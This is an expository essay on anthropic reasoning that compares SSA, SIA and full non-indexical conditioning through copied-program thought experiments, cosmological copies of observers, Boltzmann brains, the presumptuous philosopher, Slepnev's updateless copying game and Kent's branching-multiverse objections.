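Forgetting reverses the shift. In the original hall, a program that has seen twenty flips and deletes all but the last falls from nearly 1,000 to 1 to 2 to 1. If it deletes that one too, it returns to even odds. A program with room for only its latest ten flips would stay at 638 to 1 for as long as it ran. Some reversal is normal under any rule, since a program that forgets a "high" from the power meter should go back to 50%. But the meter reading depended on how many machines were running, while the deleted flips came from a fair coin, which lands heads half the time however many machines are running.

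### Whether the flips are evidence

The operator can test whether a program has learned anything by reading its reports. If her coin fell heads, the lone program reports a 50% probability that 999 other copies exist at the start, 67% after one flip and 99.9% after twenty, so it ends up almost certain of something false. If the coin fell tails, each of the thousand programs reports the same percentages at the same times. One program's reports therefore don't help her tell how the coin fell.

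If the program conditions on what it saw itself, the flips don't change its odds. Its chance of seeing a given series is 2⁻ᵏ on both hypotheses, so SSA (with only exact copies in the reference class) stays at 1 to 1 and SIA stays at 1,000 to 1, as with the temperatures. Barlow proves that an observation of this kind doesn't change SIA's weighting by number of observers. He also proves that conditioning on "someone saw this" gives the same result as SIA when no two observers can see the same thing. FNC's odds therefore move from SSA's to SIA's. The factor of 1,000 comes from the operator's description of the hall, which the program had before the flips.

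The speed of the change depends on how likely two copies are to have the same experience, which an experimenter can control. Van Horn (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, defends FNC and works through several cases in which someone wakes once on heads and twice on tails, with no memory of the first waking. If both wakings are exactly alike, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If the experimenters put a white marble by the bed on one day and a black one on the other, the probability drops to 1/3 as soon as the sleeper sees a marble. If the sleeper is an AI that receives only random bits, the probability falls from 1/2 to 2/5 after one bit, 4/11 after two, and 1/(3 − 2⁻ᵏ) after k bits, approaching 1/3.

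The same is true in the hall. If the operator dealt every program a different card from a shuffled pack of a thousand, a single card would bring FNC's odds to the full 1,000 to 1. If she flipped one coin and broadcast the result to all the machines, even a million flips would leave the odds unchanged. A program might see heads whether it had its own coin or shared one, but FNC's odds depend on whether any other programs would have seen heads too.

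Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, finds a similar fault in a case where the number of observers is known. Conitzer's example concerns a person who wakes on two days. In the hall, it would involve two machines that are both certain to run, each with one coin to flip. If a program sees heads, the probability that the two coins match should be 1/2, because the result of one fair coin doesn't indicate whether another will match it. The Halfer Rule, which Conitzer criticizes, only discards the possible worlds that the evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Seeing heads rules out the world where both coins land tails and leaves three equally likely worlds. The coins match in only one of them, so the rule gives 1/3.

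The rule also gives 1/3 if the program sees tails, and returns to 1/2 when the program later learns which machine it is on. The probability therefore falls and rises predictably, even though the program has forgotten nothing. FNC gets even this simple case right only if the agent has rich memories. It makes the same mistake for a program that remembers only its one flip, but not for Neal's human subjects. In the world with two heads, there are two chances for someone with all of a subject's other memories to see heads, which doubles that world's weight and brings the answer back to 1/2.

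*Too clever by halving* (Button, Rothschild and Spectre, 2024) argues against answering 1/2 in the amnesia puzzle without relying on comparisons between beliefs held at different times, which one might suspect of causing the trouble. It uses what it calls the Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle. If you would give a claim probability r supposing that C is true, and also r supposing that C is false, you should give it r when you don't know whether C is true. The paper distinguishes this from the more controversial Reflection Principle, which concerns what an agent expects to believe later.

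Their principle applies to a program whose first coin has landed but is still covered. Under FNC, the probability that there are a thousand copies would be 2/3 whether the program saw heads or tails, so the program should assign 2/3 before it looks. With twenty covered flips, the same argument gives 99.9%. Anyone who accepts both the principle and FNC's later odds should therefore have adopted SIA's odds at the outset.

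Van Horn's defense of FNC suggests a way to avoid this problem. Van Horn argues that classical logic has no "now" or "here", so probability theory doesn't apply to claims that depend on such words. "My coin landed heads" would be such a claim. FNC replaces it with "some program saw heads", and replaces "my coin landed tails" with "some program saw tails". With a thousand programs, both replacements are almost certainly true, so neither is the negation of the other, and the sure-thing principle doesn't apply. This is consistent, but it leaves the program unable to assign a probability even to the result of its own flip, which it has seen.

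### Replies to Armstrong

Van Horn holds that a program that has seen more flips has more information, so its probability should change. Some readers of Armstrong's posts reply instead that conservation of expected evidence need not hold when observers multiply. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* shows that SIA violates it too. Suppose someone tosses a coin and duplicates you immediately on tails, or after a minute on heads. During that minute, SIA gives odds of 2 to 1 on tails, but you know that the odds will be 1 to 1 when the minute is up. Armstrong answers that if you can hold one set of odds while knowing that you will soon hold another, probabilities are no longer a coherent account of belief. A reader objects that this isn't incoherent, since you might know that somebody is about to brainwash you.

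In a better defense of SIA, another reader argues that duplication makes you lose information. During the minute, you know that you are not a duplicate made on heads, because no such duplicate exists yet, but afterward you can't be sure. The principle allows for agents that expect to lose information, so SIA may not violate it. This defense doesn't work for FNC in the hall, where all the programs were running before the first flip and each one knows strictly more after a flip than before.

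Another reply concerns action instead of belief. One reader argues that FNC leads to the right choices if an agent treats itself as deciding for every copy with exactly its memories, and for no others. The table supports this, since the odds in each row times the number of programs per series equal 1,000, apart from rounding. As the flips accumulate, the program becomes more confident that there are a thousand copies, but its decision covers fewer of them.

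Suppose each press of a button gains the charity $1 if the coin fell tails and costs it $500 if the coin fell heads. Before the program flips its own coin, it gives heads and tails even odds. But all thousand copies would press together on tails, so the charity stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500, and the program presses. After twenty flips, it is almost certainly deciding only for itself, but the odds of tails are now nearly 1,000 to 1, so it still presses. A program that ignored its copies would not press until the tenth flip, when the odds of tails pass 500 to 1.

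The operator could make money from a program like that. Before the flips, she pays it 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin fell tails. After twenty flips, she sells the ticket back for 99.9 cents. Every running program has then lost 49.9 cents, whichever way the coin fell. Conitzer reports that Draper and Pust used a similar pair of bets against David Lewis's answer to the amnesia puzzle. A program that took its copies into account would have asked for 99.9 cents before the flips, because on tails a thousand programs would be selling the same ticket. Armstrong concludes that anthropic probability is not a coherent concept and that problems about copies belong to decision theory.

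Neal would reject the setup, at least for people. He writes that it is arguably impossible in principle for two wakings to feel exactly alike, since a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and the sleeper's heart rate and blood sugar will differ too. Ten independent yes-or-no differences would bring FNC's odds most of the way to SIA's for a thousand copies, and a person would accumulate that many almost at once. The difficulty would then persist only in a universe so immense that someone else has all of your memories by chance. But a program can have much shorter memories than a person, and the operator controls everything that goes into them. If a thousand copies are running and each remembers only five flips, each should expect about thirty others to have the same memories.

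## Astronomers whose data are repeated elsewhere in the universe

Some cosmologists think our universe is large enough to contain other astronomers, far away, with exactly our memories and records. If so, neither group can tell from its data which of the two it is.

Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Many worlds in one*, argue for this in two steps. First, only a finite number of histories can unfold in a region the size of the visible universe. Quantum uncertainty makes states that are too close together impossible to tell apart, so such a region has a finite number of distinct states, roughly e to the power 10¹²². Without this limit, even one room would seem to have infinitely many states, because, as *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) points out, one could move a chair by a centimeter, half a centimeter, a quarter of a centimeter and so on. To count whole histories, Garriga and Vilenkin divide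 the region's past into small cells of space and time, and sort the value of each physical quantity in each cell into a limited number of bins. Even with extremely small cells, they find at most about e to the power 10²⁴⁴ histories.

Second, there are infinitely many such regions. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast, and in most versions this expansion never stops everywhere at once. Each part where it does stop becomes an infinite space full of galaxies. With infinitely many regions and finitely many histories, some history must repeat, though it need not be ours. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* adds that the regions develop independently and that every possible history has some chance of occurring in each. Then, with probability 1, every possible history, including ours, occurs infinitely many times.

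Garriga and Vilenkin describe their argument as plausible but far from a rigorous proof. If there are infinitely many copies, it is also hard to define phrases like "half of the copies". Cosmologists call this the measure problem. Most of the arguments below avoid it by assuming a universe that is finite but big enough to contain many copies of us.

### Which astronomers are we?

Unlike the machines in the hall, which receive the same feed for as long as they run, astronomers who have the same data today may see different things tomorrow. This makes it hard to say what a theory predicts any one group will see.

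In *The Xerographic Distribution*, Srednicki and Hartle (2010) use an imaginary universe that is finite and deterministic to explain the problem. A full theory of it consists of the laws of motion and the initial state, which together fix everything that happens. Suppose such a theory implies that astronomers on exactly three planets have our data, and that a supernova will appear tomorrow in the skies of two of them. Someone outside the universe could check these predictions, which Srednicki and Hartle call *third-person*. Whether we will see a supernova is a *first-person* prediction, which the theory can't make because it doesn't determine which of the three planets is ours.

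To make a first-person prediction, we also need a probability for being each copy. Srednicki and Hartle call this the *xerographic distribution* ξ, after photocopying. If ξ gives each planet a probability of 1/3, we should expect a supernova with probability 2/3. If ξ gives the third planet a probability of 1, we should expect none. They argue that observation therefore tests only a theory T together with a distribution ξ, a pair they call a framework. If the supernova fails to appear, we can give up the theory, or keep it and decide that we were probably on the third planet. Quantum mechanics doesn't remove this choice, because its probabilities also concern what happens at each place, not which place is ours.

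Friederich (2018), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, objects that nobody can test ξ as one tests a theory. Suppose a dungeon holds a hundred prisoners in separate cells, and ninety of the cells are painted blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who spreads her probability evenly over the cells thinks hers is blue with probability 90%. She then learns that it is blue. If she treats the even distribution as a hypothesis that predicted this successfully, she will keep it, although it still gives her a 10% chance of being in a red cell. She should instead change the distribution to 1/90 for each blue cell and zero for each red one. Repeated tosses can reveal a coin's bias because the coin really has one, but the prisoner has no "true" ξ to discover, only the fact of which cell she is in. Friederich's objection seems right, but it doesn't remove the original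 difficulty, because the prisoner still needs some distribution to start from.

Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, considers simplified theories that predict how many kinds of particle make up most of the universe's dark matter. Different combinations of a theory and an assumption about how typical we are can predict the same number, so we could not tell which combination is right by measuring it.

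### Red cycles and blue cycles

Hartle and Srednicki had earlier tried to do without ξ in *Are We Typical?* (2007). They argued that we know only that our data occur at least once somewhere, so we should judge each theory by how probable it makes that.

They illustrate this with a universe that goes through N cycles, each either red or blue. The colors might stand for two temperatures of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. Observers exist in each cycle with probability p, whatever its color, and they see the color without error. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles and p is 1%. One theory implies that all the cycles are red, and the other that 500 are red and 500 blue. We consider the theories equally probable, and then we observe that our cycle is red.

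The chance that no observers exist in any of N_R red cycles is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N_R times, so

P(someone sees red) = 1 − (1 − p)^N_R

The probability that somebody sees red is 99.996% if all 1,000 cycles are red and 99.3% if only half are. Dividing the first figure by the second gives odds of 1.007 to 1 in favor of all red, so the probability of that theory rises from 50% to 50.2%. We learn almost nothing from seeing red, because somebody was nearly certain to see it on either theory.

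The result depends heavily on how common observers are.

| Chance of observers in each cycle | Someone sees red, if all are red | Someone sees red, if half are red | Odds in favor of all red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 39% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1% | 99.996% | 99.3% | 1.007 to 1 |
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 to 1 |

When observers are very rare, we are probably the only ones, so "someone sees red" amounts to "we see red". As observers become more common, seeing red becomes weaker evidence. In a universe with infinitely many red cycles, it would provide no evidence at all, even if blue cycles vastly outnumbered red ones.

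Barlow considers this a simple mistake, the same improper conditioning as in the coin flips. "Someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" can both be true, and if half the cycles are red, their probabilities add up to nearly 199%. When Barlow conditions on what one observer sees, a theory with M red cycles out of N has probability M/(M + N) against the all-red theory. If half the cycles are red, this is 1/3, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of all red, however common observers are. SIA and SSA both give this answer, because the two theories imply the same expected number of observers and differ only in what those observers see.

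Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, accept that "at least one" cannot separate theories of a very large universe, so they use ξ instead. If we assume we are typical of all observers, our chance of seeing red is 1 on the first theory and 1/2 on the second, which again favors all red by 2 to 1. But if we assume only that we are typical of observers with our data, everyone in that group sees red by definition, and the odds go back to 1.007 to 1.

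Srednicki and Hartle's method can also compare the two assumptions. If we are sure that half the cycles are red, seeing red favors "we are typical of observers who see red" over "we are typical of all observers" by about 2 to 1. They acknowledge that the first assumption explains the data only trivially. Anyone can make the data look likely by choosing a group of observers after seeing the data.

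### Weighting universes by their observers

By 2026, Azhar had come to defend typicality. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) propose a single rule for getting first-person predictions from any theory. The rule concerns *observer-instants*. An observer-instant is an observer at a particular moment, and its *subjective state* is everything the observer believes at that moment about herself and her surroundings, true or false.

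Their *Principle of Self-Locating Indifference* uses a long list of universes generated from the theory, on which each possible universe appears as often as its probability requires. An observer should make predictions as if someone had picked her observer-instant at random from all those on the list in her subjective state. If P(U) is the probability that the theory gives to universe U, and n(U) is the number of observer-instants in her state that U contains, then

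P(she is in U) = P(U) × n(U) ÷ (the sum of P × n over all possible universes)

In their example, a theory allows two universes. The first has probability 1/3 and contains one observer in the relevant state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has probability 2/3 and contains two such observers, one of whom will have a heart attack. A list of 300 universes would include about 100 of the first kind, with 100 observers, and 200 of the second kind, with 400 observers. Of these 500 observers, 300 will have heart attacks, so each should assign a 60% probability to having one. Weighting the universes only by their probabilities would give 67%.

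Hartle and Srednicki would object that nobody picked us at random from anything. They call it the "selection fallacy" to reason as if someone had. Azhar and colleagues reply with a story about five clones who wake in identical rooms, numbered in the order the clones were made. The experimenters also shuffle the numbers 1 to 5 at random and give one to each clone. Although the room numbers were not assigned at random, a clone who knows neither of its numbers has no more reason to favor room 3 than the shuffled number 3, and bets on the two would do equally well.

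Their main argument for typicality is that it leads more people to the truth. They borrow an example from Alexander Vilenkin, in which everyone at a conference wears a hat, 80% of the hats are white, and nobody can see their own. If everyone bets on white, 80% win, whereas only half would win by guessing at random. After twenty such conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white have won more often than lost.

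The same holds for measurements. In another example, many observers in the same subjective state measure a quantity with an instrument whose random error is about 1%. Some take their readings at face value. Others believe they are atypical and expect readings 10% above the true value, so they correct for this. About 95% of the first group estimate the quantity to within 2%, compared with about three in a quadrillion of the second. Azhar and colleagues argue that any assumption of atypicality must either distort some measurement in this way or make no difference.

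This argument supports treating the copies within one universe equally, but it doesn't show that universes with more copies should get more weight. Suppose a theory gives equal probability to a universe with a million observers in your state and a universe with only one. If every observer guesses that they are in the large universe, almost all the observers in the two universes combined are right. But that guess is right in only one of the two universes, and so is the opposite guess. The argument favors the large universe only if we pool observers from different possible universes, most of which don't exist, and that step is what is in dispute. In the measurement example, Azhar and colleagues assume that we already know which universe is real.

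Azhar and colleagues therefore give a separate argument for the weighting. Suppose an outsider numbers the observers in your state in each universe, and you learn that you are number 1. Each universe contains exactly one observer with that number, so they assume that you should now consider the two universes equally likely. But in the large universe, you were equally likely to have any number from 1 to a million. The odds can be even after you learn your number only if they were a million to one in favor of the large universe before.

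Someone who follows SSA would reject the assumption that the odds are even after you learn your number, because they start with even odds and treat "I am number 1" as a million times more likely in the small universe. Barlow's work suggests a reply. If the outsider, who doesn't know which universe is real, phones observer number 1, someone is certain to answer in either universe, so the outsider's odds remain even. The observer who answers has the same information, so it would be strange for the two of them to keep disagreeing.

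### Intelligent life on Jupiter

Hartle and Srednicki's best-known argument against typicality imagines two theories of how intelligent life develops. One predicts that Jupiter's atmosphere contains far more intelligent beings than there are humans, and the other predicts that it contains none. If we had to be typical of intelligent beings in the solar system, we could rule out the first theory without observing Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki consider this absurd. In their calculation, the number of Jovians doesn't affect how well a theory fits our data, because the data include a count of humans but not of Jovians.

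Defenders of typicality have several replies. *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) avoids the absurd conclusion by using SIA. If there are a thousand Jovians for every human, SIA multiplies the odds on the Jovian theory by 1,001, and our being human divides them by the same factor, so the odds don't change. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) argues that we already know from our data that we are not Jovians, so we have no reason to count ourselves among them. Friederich likewise recommends counting only the observers one might be, for all one knows.

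Azhar and colleagues agree that the conclusion is absurd, but say that their principle doesn't lead to it, because humans and Jovians are not in the same subjective state. They then change the story so that the principle does apply. "Jovians" are now people on Earth who carry a gene that nobody can detect, and nobody has counted the population. Both theories imply that 100 million people lack the gene, but theory A implies that another 100 billion carry it, while theory B implies that nobody does. You catch "Jovian flu", and your doctor, who believes theory A, gives you a drug that cures carriers in three days but gives everyone else a painful rash for a month.

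You get the rash, which had a 1 in 1,001 chance on theory A and was certain on theory B, so the odds on theory A fall by a factor of 1,001. Here it seems reasonable to conclude from your own case that the other population probably doesn't exist.

### Boltzmann brains

Some copies of us might have false memories. If the universe keeps expanding as the standard cosmological model suggests, it will approach an almost empty state with a tiny temperature. Random fluctuations in such a state can produce any arrangement of matter, including a brain with all your present memories, which physicists call a *Boltzmann brain*. The chance of one forming in any given place and time is extremely small, but if the empty state lasts long enough, Boltzmann brains will vastly outnumber people with ordinary histories.

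A typical observer with your memories would then be a Boltzmann brain, and would almost certainly see its apparent surroundings dissolve at once. Srednicki and Hartle suggest waiting a few seconds. If nothing dissolves, you have strong evidence against combining this theory with an even ξ. They would keep the theory and choose a ξ that gives no probability to being a Boltzmann brain. They say that this is a working assumption, and that all of science already relies on the assumption that our records are faithful.

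Azhar and colleagues would give up the theory instead. Suppose you consider two theories equally probable. On theory 1, every observer in your state has an ordinary history. On theory 2, only one in a million does. You then have a 50% chance of being an ordinary observer in a theory 1 universe, nearly a 50% chance of being a Boltzmann brain in a theory 2 universe, and only a 0.00005% chance of being an ordinary observer in a theory 2 universe. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of physics are an accident and you can't do science. Theory 2 is therefore useless to scientists, though Azhar and colleagues say that no logically sound argument can show it to be false. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* similarly concludes that such theories cannot be both true and justifiably believed.

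They also think that a freely chosen ξ would let almost any theory survive. In a large enough universe, some astronomers with records otherwise like ours will measure a microwave background of 5 degrees above absolute zero instead of about 3. One could make the theory predict 5 degrees by choosing a ξ on which we are those astronomers.

Further observation can't settle this disagreement, because two frameworks can differ enormously in how many copies of us exist and still agree about everything we will see. A theory without Boltzmann brains, combined with an even ξ, leads us to expect an orderly future, and so does a theory with countless Boltzmann brains combined with a ξ that gives them no weight.

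### The presumptuous philosopher

Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher is the standard objection to favoring worlds with more observers. As *Is Many Likelier than Few?* retells it, physicists have narrowed their search to two theories. On T₁, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on T₂, it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because T₂ is already about a trillion times more likely.

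Suppose they run the experiment anyway and the result favors T₁ by a million to one. The philosopher, who started with odds of a trillion to one on T₂, still favors it by a million to one and attributes the result to faulty equipment. With a larger difference in the number of observers, no realistic experiment could change the philosopher's mind. If T₂ implies infinitely many observers, the preference for it becomes infinite. Neal's full non-indexical conditioning leads to the same trillionfold shift when the observers have detailed enough memories.

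*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* accepts the philosopher's conclusion, provided the two theories seemed about equally likely before anyone considered the number of observers. Barlow considers the problem less serious than those facing SSA. Azhar and colleagues call it a "patent absurdity" and say their rule avoids it. They weight universes by the number of observers only when calculating what a single theory predicts. When they compare theories, each keeps its ordinary prior, so T₁ and T₂ start at even odds and the physicists have a reason to run their experiment.

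This answers the objection as Bostrom stated it, but the problem returns if the story is changed slightly. Suppose that there is only one theory, on which a random event in the early universe led to either a trillion trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, with equal probability. The number of observers is now part of what a single theory predicts. If all of them are in the same subjective state, the 2026 rule gives odds of a trillion to one in favor of the larger universe, just as the philosopher did. The physicists could be planning the same experiment as before. The only difference is that they are now uncertain about how one theory's random event turned out, rather than about which theory is true.

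The flu story depends on the same distinction. When A and B were separate theories, the rash was strong evidence that there were no carriers. Suppose instead that they are two equally likely outcomes of a single theory, in which chance decided whether the Jovian gene ever arose. Before treatment, the rule makes the universe with carriers 1,001 times as likely as the one without, because it contains 1,001 times as many people who might be you. The rash then divides the odds by 1,001, which returns them to the even odds that the theory itself assigns.

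*How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that if only one of two theories can be true, the number of observers should not affect which one we pick. If both describe real parts of one universe, we are more likely to be in the part with more observers, and the philosopher is not being presumptuous. The possible outcomes of a random event in the early universe are not all real parts of one universe, since only one of them happened. By this standard, the 2026 rule gives weight to observers who may never have existed.

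Azhar and colleagues could reply that this weighting puts a theory at risk. In the single-theory version, the rule makes the theory predict the larger universe almost with certainty. If the experiment shows that the universe is small, the result is strong evidence against the whole theory, and a rival that predicted a small universe would become more probable than it. The philosopher's confidence in T₂ carried no such risk for SIA itself. Even so, the choice between treating a possibility as a separate theory and treating it as a random outcome can change the odds by a factor of a trillion, though it would not matter in ordinary statistics.

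### Learning about copies from a physical theory

Astronomers can test the physics that implies their copies exist, even though they can't visit them. Garriga and Vilenkin's infinitely many regions follow from inflation, which also has consequences that we can look for in our own sky. This is indirect learning, like the program's inferring the number of machines from the climate.

Suppose three theories each have a probability of one third. Our data occur only once on the first theory, a thousand times on the second, and a million times on the third. The second and third theories have the same laws and differ only in how far space extends. Both give a 90% chance of finding a certain pattern in the microwave background, while the first gives 10%. If astronomers find the pattern, the probability of the first theory drops from 33% to 5%, and the other two rise to 47% each. The astronomers' confidence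 that they have copies therefore rises from 67% to 95%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to more than 99%.

No number of such clues would help the astronomers choose between a thousand copies and a million, because both theories give every clue the same probability. Hartle and Srednicki made a version of this point in 2007, when they stated that models certain to contain our data at least once are indistinguishable, however many other exact copies they contain. Under SIA, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of a million copies, both before and after the observations. Under the 2026 rule, the odds are 1 to 1 if the two possibilities are separate theories, and 1,000 to 1 in favor of a million if they are outcomes of one theory.

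Even the first kind of learning relies on an assumption about which copy we are. Srednicki and Hartle consider physicists who measure a constant of nature in a universe so large that identical laboratories elsewhere are doing the same. Suppose that there are a billion such laboratories, and that each one's instrument has a one in a million chance of giving a certain false reading. About a thousand laboratories will get that reading, so it is practically certain that some laboratory gets it, whatever the constant's true value. The reading is strong evidence only if the physicists assume that their laboratory is typical. Srednicki and Hartle agree that every experimenter makes this assumption, and think that it should be explicit.

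The copies may also become reachable. Garriga and Vilenkin point out that light has not yet had time to travel between these distant regions, but that information could pass between them in the future, and that we might even be able to travel to one and compare histories. If two theories put different numbers of copies within reach, they predict different findings for such travelers, and observation could eventually decide between them. It could not if the extra copies were in places from which no signal would ever reach us.

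## Repeated copying with different outcomes and intact memories

When the programs in the hall flipped their own coins, they saw different results, but the number of programs stayed the same. Suppose instead that the operator copies a program after each event in a series, making more copies after some outcomes than others, and that every copy remembers all the outcomes in its own past. Some records will then belong to many copies and others to only a few, so a copy might hope to learn something from its record.

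*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, a 2018 post by Vladimir Slepnev, describes a game of this kind. In each round, you may be copied, with odds of N to 1 against it. If the copying happens, there are N² copies of you afterward, and if it doesn't, there is still only one of you. Before each round, you choose between a bet that pays every copy a dollar if the copying happens and a bet that pays you a dollar if it doesn't. Everyone who exists at the end of a round remembers all the earlier rounds and plays the next one.

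If N = 10, the chance of copying is 1 in 11 and the event leaves 100 copies. SSA keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world, so the odds are 10 to 1 that you will find no copying happened, and you should take the second bet. SIA multiplies the probability of copying by 100, so the odds become 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, that you will find yourself among the copies, and you should take the first bet.

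Suppose you start out sure of SSA, and the copying happens in five of the first eight rounds. Under SSA, the chance of five or more copyings was about 1 in 3,600. Slepnev thinks that after enough such surprises you would be tempted to treat them as evidence for SIA.

In a similar game without copies, this would be the right response. Someone tosses a coin in secret, once, before the first round. On heads, a light flashes in each round with probability 10/11, and on tails with probability 1/11. Each flash is ten times as probable on heads, and each round without a flash is ten times as probable on tails. Five flashes in eight rounds therefore give odds of

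10⁵ ÷ 10³ = 100 to 1

in favor of heads, and you should bet on a flash in the ninth round.

Slepnev shows that an agent can play the copying game in the same way, even though the game has no hidden coin. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), so it chooses at the outset the plan it values most for all its possible copies, then carries it out without revising its values. It values a dollar paid to everyone with a given history at the average of the weights that SSA and SIA give that history.

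For simplicity, suppose that one event in each round applies to all the copies alive at the time. Under SSA, a particular history with five copyings has its ordinary probability, (1/11)⁵ × (10/11)³. SIA multiplies the probability of every history by the number of copies in it. If we rescale the weights of all the histories to add up to 1, this one has a weight of (10/11)⁵ × (1/11)³, a hundred times its weight under SSA.

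A copy with this history now has to bet on round nine. If we call its SSA weight 1 and its SIA weight 100, the two bets are worth

bet on copying: 100 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11 = 91

bet against copying: 100 × 1/11 + 1 × 10/11 = 10

so it bets on copying. In a history with three copyings and five rounds without, the numbers are reversed and the copy bets against. The agent still gives each rule half the weight when it values its copies as a whole, but a copy with five copyings in its past is deciding mainly for people who matter a great deal under SIA and very little under SSA.

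### What the players have learned

The player who sees flashes learns something about how a coin landed. In the copying game, everyone with five copyings in their past knows that there are exactly ten billion copies with that history, and followers of SSA and SIA agree about this. These players seem to learn which rule to use for weighting the copies. Slepnev acknowledges that, from a neutral standpoint, we can't tell what they are learning.

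Suppose ten billion people each start their own game and play eight rounds. The table shows what their copies should conclude if they start with even odds between the rules.

| Rounds with copying | Odds, SIA to SSA | Share of starters | Share of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 million | 47% | 5 in a billion |
| 2 | 1 to 10,000 | 13% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1 to 100 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
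| 5 | 100 to 1 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 10,000 to 1 | 0.001% | 13% |
| 8 | 100 million to 1 | 5 in a billion | 47% |

More than 99% of the starters leave only copies whose records favor SSA, but more than 99% of all the copies have records that favor SIA. A commenter on the post makes this point and adds that each player would learn which rule is true for themselves but for nobody else. Each group is right by its own way of counting, so the experiment can't show that either rule is better.

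One could add further rules to the mixture. A reader objects that you will always be the original, since the copies are new people, so you should expect copying only 1 time in 11 and never expect to find yourself in a new body. Slepnev replies that the agent could give this view a third of the weight. Suppose that copying happens in the first round and everyone can then see whether they are in the original body. The new view gives the original a weight of 1/11, compared with 1/110 under SIA and 1/1,100 under SSA, so the original will act as if the new view had gained a factor of 10 over SIA and 100 over SSA. The new view gives the 99 copies no weight, so they will ignore it from then on.

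Another comment objects more generally that an agent can imitate any way of updating, even an irrational one, by choosing how much to value its copies. Suppose an agent goes through ten coin flips, each of which creates copies on tails, and every copy knows the results. The agent may care a great deal about money that copies receive just after heads, tails, heads, but hardly at all about money they receive after the next flip, whichever way it lands. Someone who saw only its bets would think it considered that sequence quite probable but both possible continuations improbable. No consistent set of probabilities allows this, because one of the continuations has to happen.

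As the objection shows, we can't tell from an agent's bets alone whether it has discovered anything. Slepnev's mixture follows the ordinary rules of probability, so its bets look like sensible learning. But Slepnev's agent will favor SIA after five copyings because it decided at the outset how much to care about people with that history. An agent that began with all its weight on SSA would bet against copying in every round, even after eight copyings in a row.

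### Three zeros for every one

In *One world versus many*, Kent (2013) describes simulated universes whose inhabitants don't know how many successors they will have. They have a machine with a red button and a paper tape. When someone presses the button, the beings who run the simulation delete that universe and start several new ones. These are identical to the old one, memories included, except that each has a new digit at the end of its tape.

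In Kent's "replicating multiverse", each press produces three universes with a 0 and one with a 1. After two presses, there are sixteen simulations. Nine have the record 00, three have 01, three have 10 and one has 11. After N presses there are 4ᴺ simulations, and the share of them with r zeros is

(number of ways to place r zeros among N digits) × (3/4)ʳ × (1/4)ᴺ⁻ʳ

This is also the probability of r heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads three times in four. The simulators don't toss a coin, but most of the inhabitants have records that look like the results of tossing such a coin. After a hundred presses, more than 98% of the simulations have between 65 and 85 zeros on their tapes.

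The inhabitants can't see that three universes share each 0. They think every press produces one branch with a 0 and one with a 1, and they suspect the branches have unequal weights. Suppose an inhabitant considers it equally likely that the weight of 0 is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and treats these weights as probabilities. She presses the button twenty times and gets fifteen zeros. This record is 3¹⁵/2²⁰, or about 13.7, times as probable if the weight is 3/4 as if it is 1/2, and 59,049 times as probable as if it is 1/4. She becomes 93% confident that the weight is 3/4.

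That answer matches the simulators' ratio of three to one. After twenty presses, about 90% of the simulations have records that favor 3/4 over the other two values, and after a hundred presses more than 99% do. So if the simulators always use the same ratio, most inhabitants can discover it from their tapes.

### Confidence in weights that don't exist

Kent's real subject is the many-worlds interpretation. Quantum theory assigns each possible result of a measurement a number, which physicists ordinarily treat as its probability. They have tested these probabilities by counting how often each result occurs. But if every result occurs in some branch, as many-worlds holds, it is hard to see why the frequencies in our branch should support the theory.

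Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, answer that frequencies can confirm a branching theory just as they confirm a theory with ordinary chances. Their account, as Kent explains it, starts by treating an inhabitant's bet on the next digit as a choice about how to divide goods among her successors. Greaves and Myrvold adapt the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for ordinary betting. If her preferences satisfy the adapted axioms, she acts as if each branch had a numerical weight and she wanted the highest weighted average for her successors. If she is unsure of the weights, she revises her opinion as the digits come in, as the inhabitant with fifteen zeros did.

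Kent objects that the axioms rule out some coherent preferences. Suppose a bet gives $10 to the successor who sees a 1 and takes $2 from each of the three who see a 0. The average gain is $1, so someone who cares about the average accepts. Someone who cares most about her worst-off successor refuses, and someone who cares only about the best-off one would accept even if the other three lost everything. Kent sees nothing irrational about caring only for the best-off successor, because she will certainly exist, whereas the best outcome of an ordinary gamble might never happen.

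Kent's main objection concerns a "weightless multiverse", where each press makes one universe with a 0 and one with a 1, and there are no weights. After twenty presses, there are 1,048,576 simulations, one for each possible record. In 15,504 of them, the inhabitants have recorded fifteen zeros and are 93% confident that the weight of 0 is 3/4. In another 15,504, they have recorded five zeros and are 93% confident that it is 1/4. In 184,756, they have recorded ten zeros and are 90% confident that it is 1/2.

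These inhabitants know that people with other records exist. But if the weight of 0 is 3/4, as the first group infers, all the branches with fewer than ten zeros together have a weight of only 0.4%, so the first group concludes that those branches hardly matter. The second group dismisses the first by the same reasoning. Each group uses the weights it has inferred to decide whose records count, and then finds that those records support its weights.

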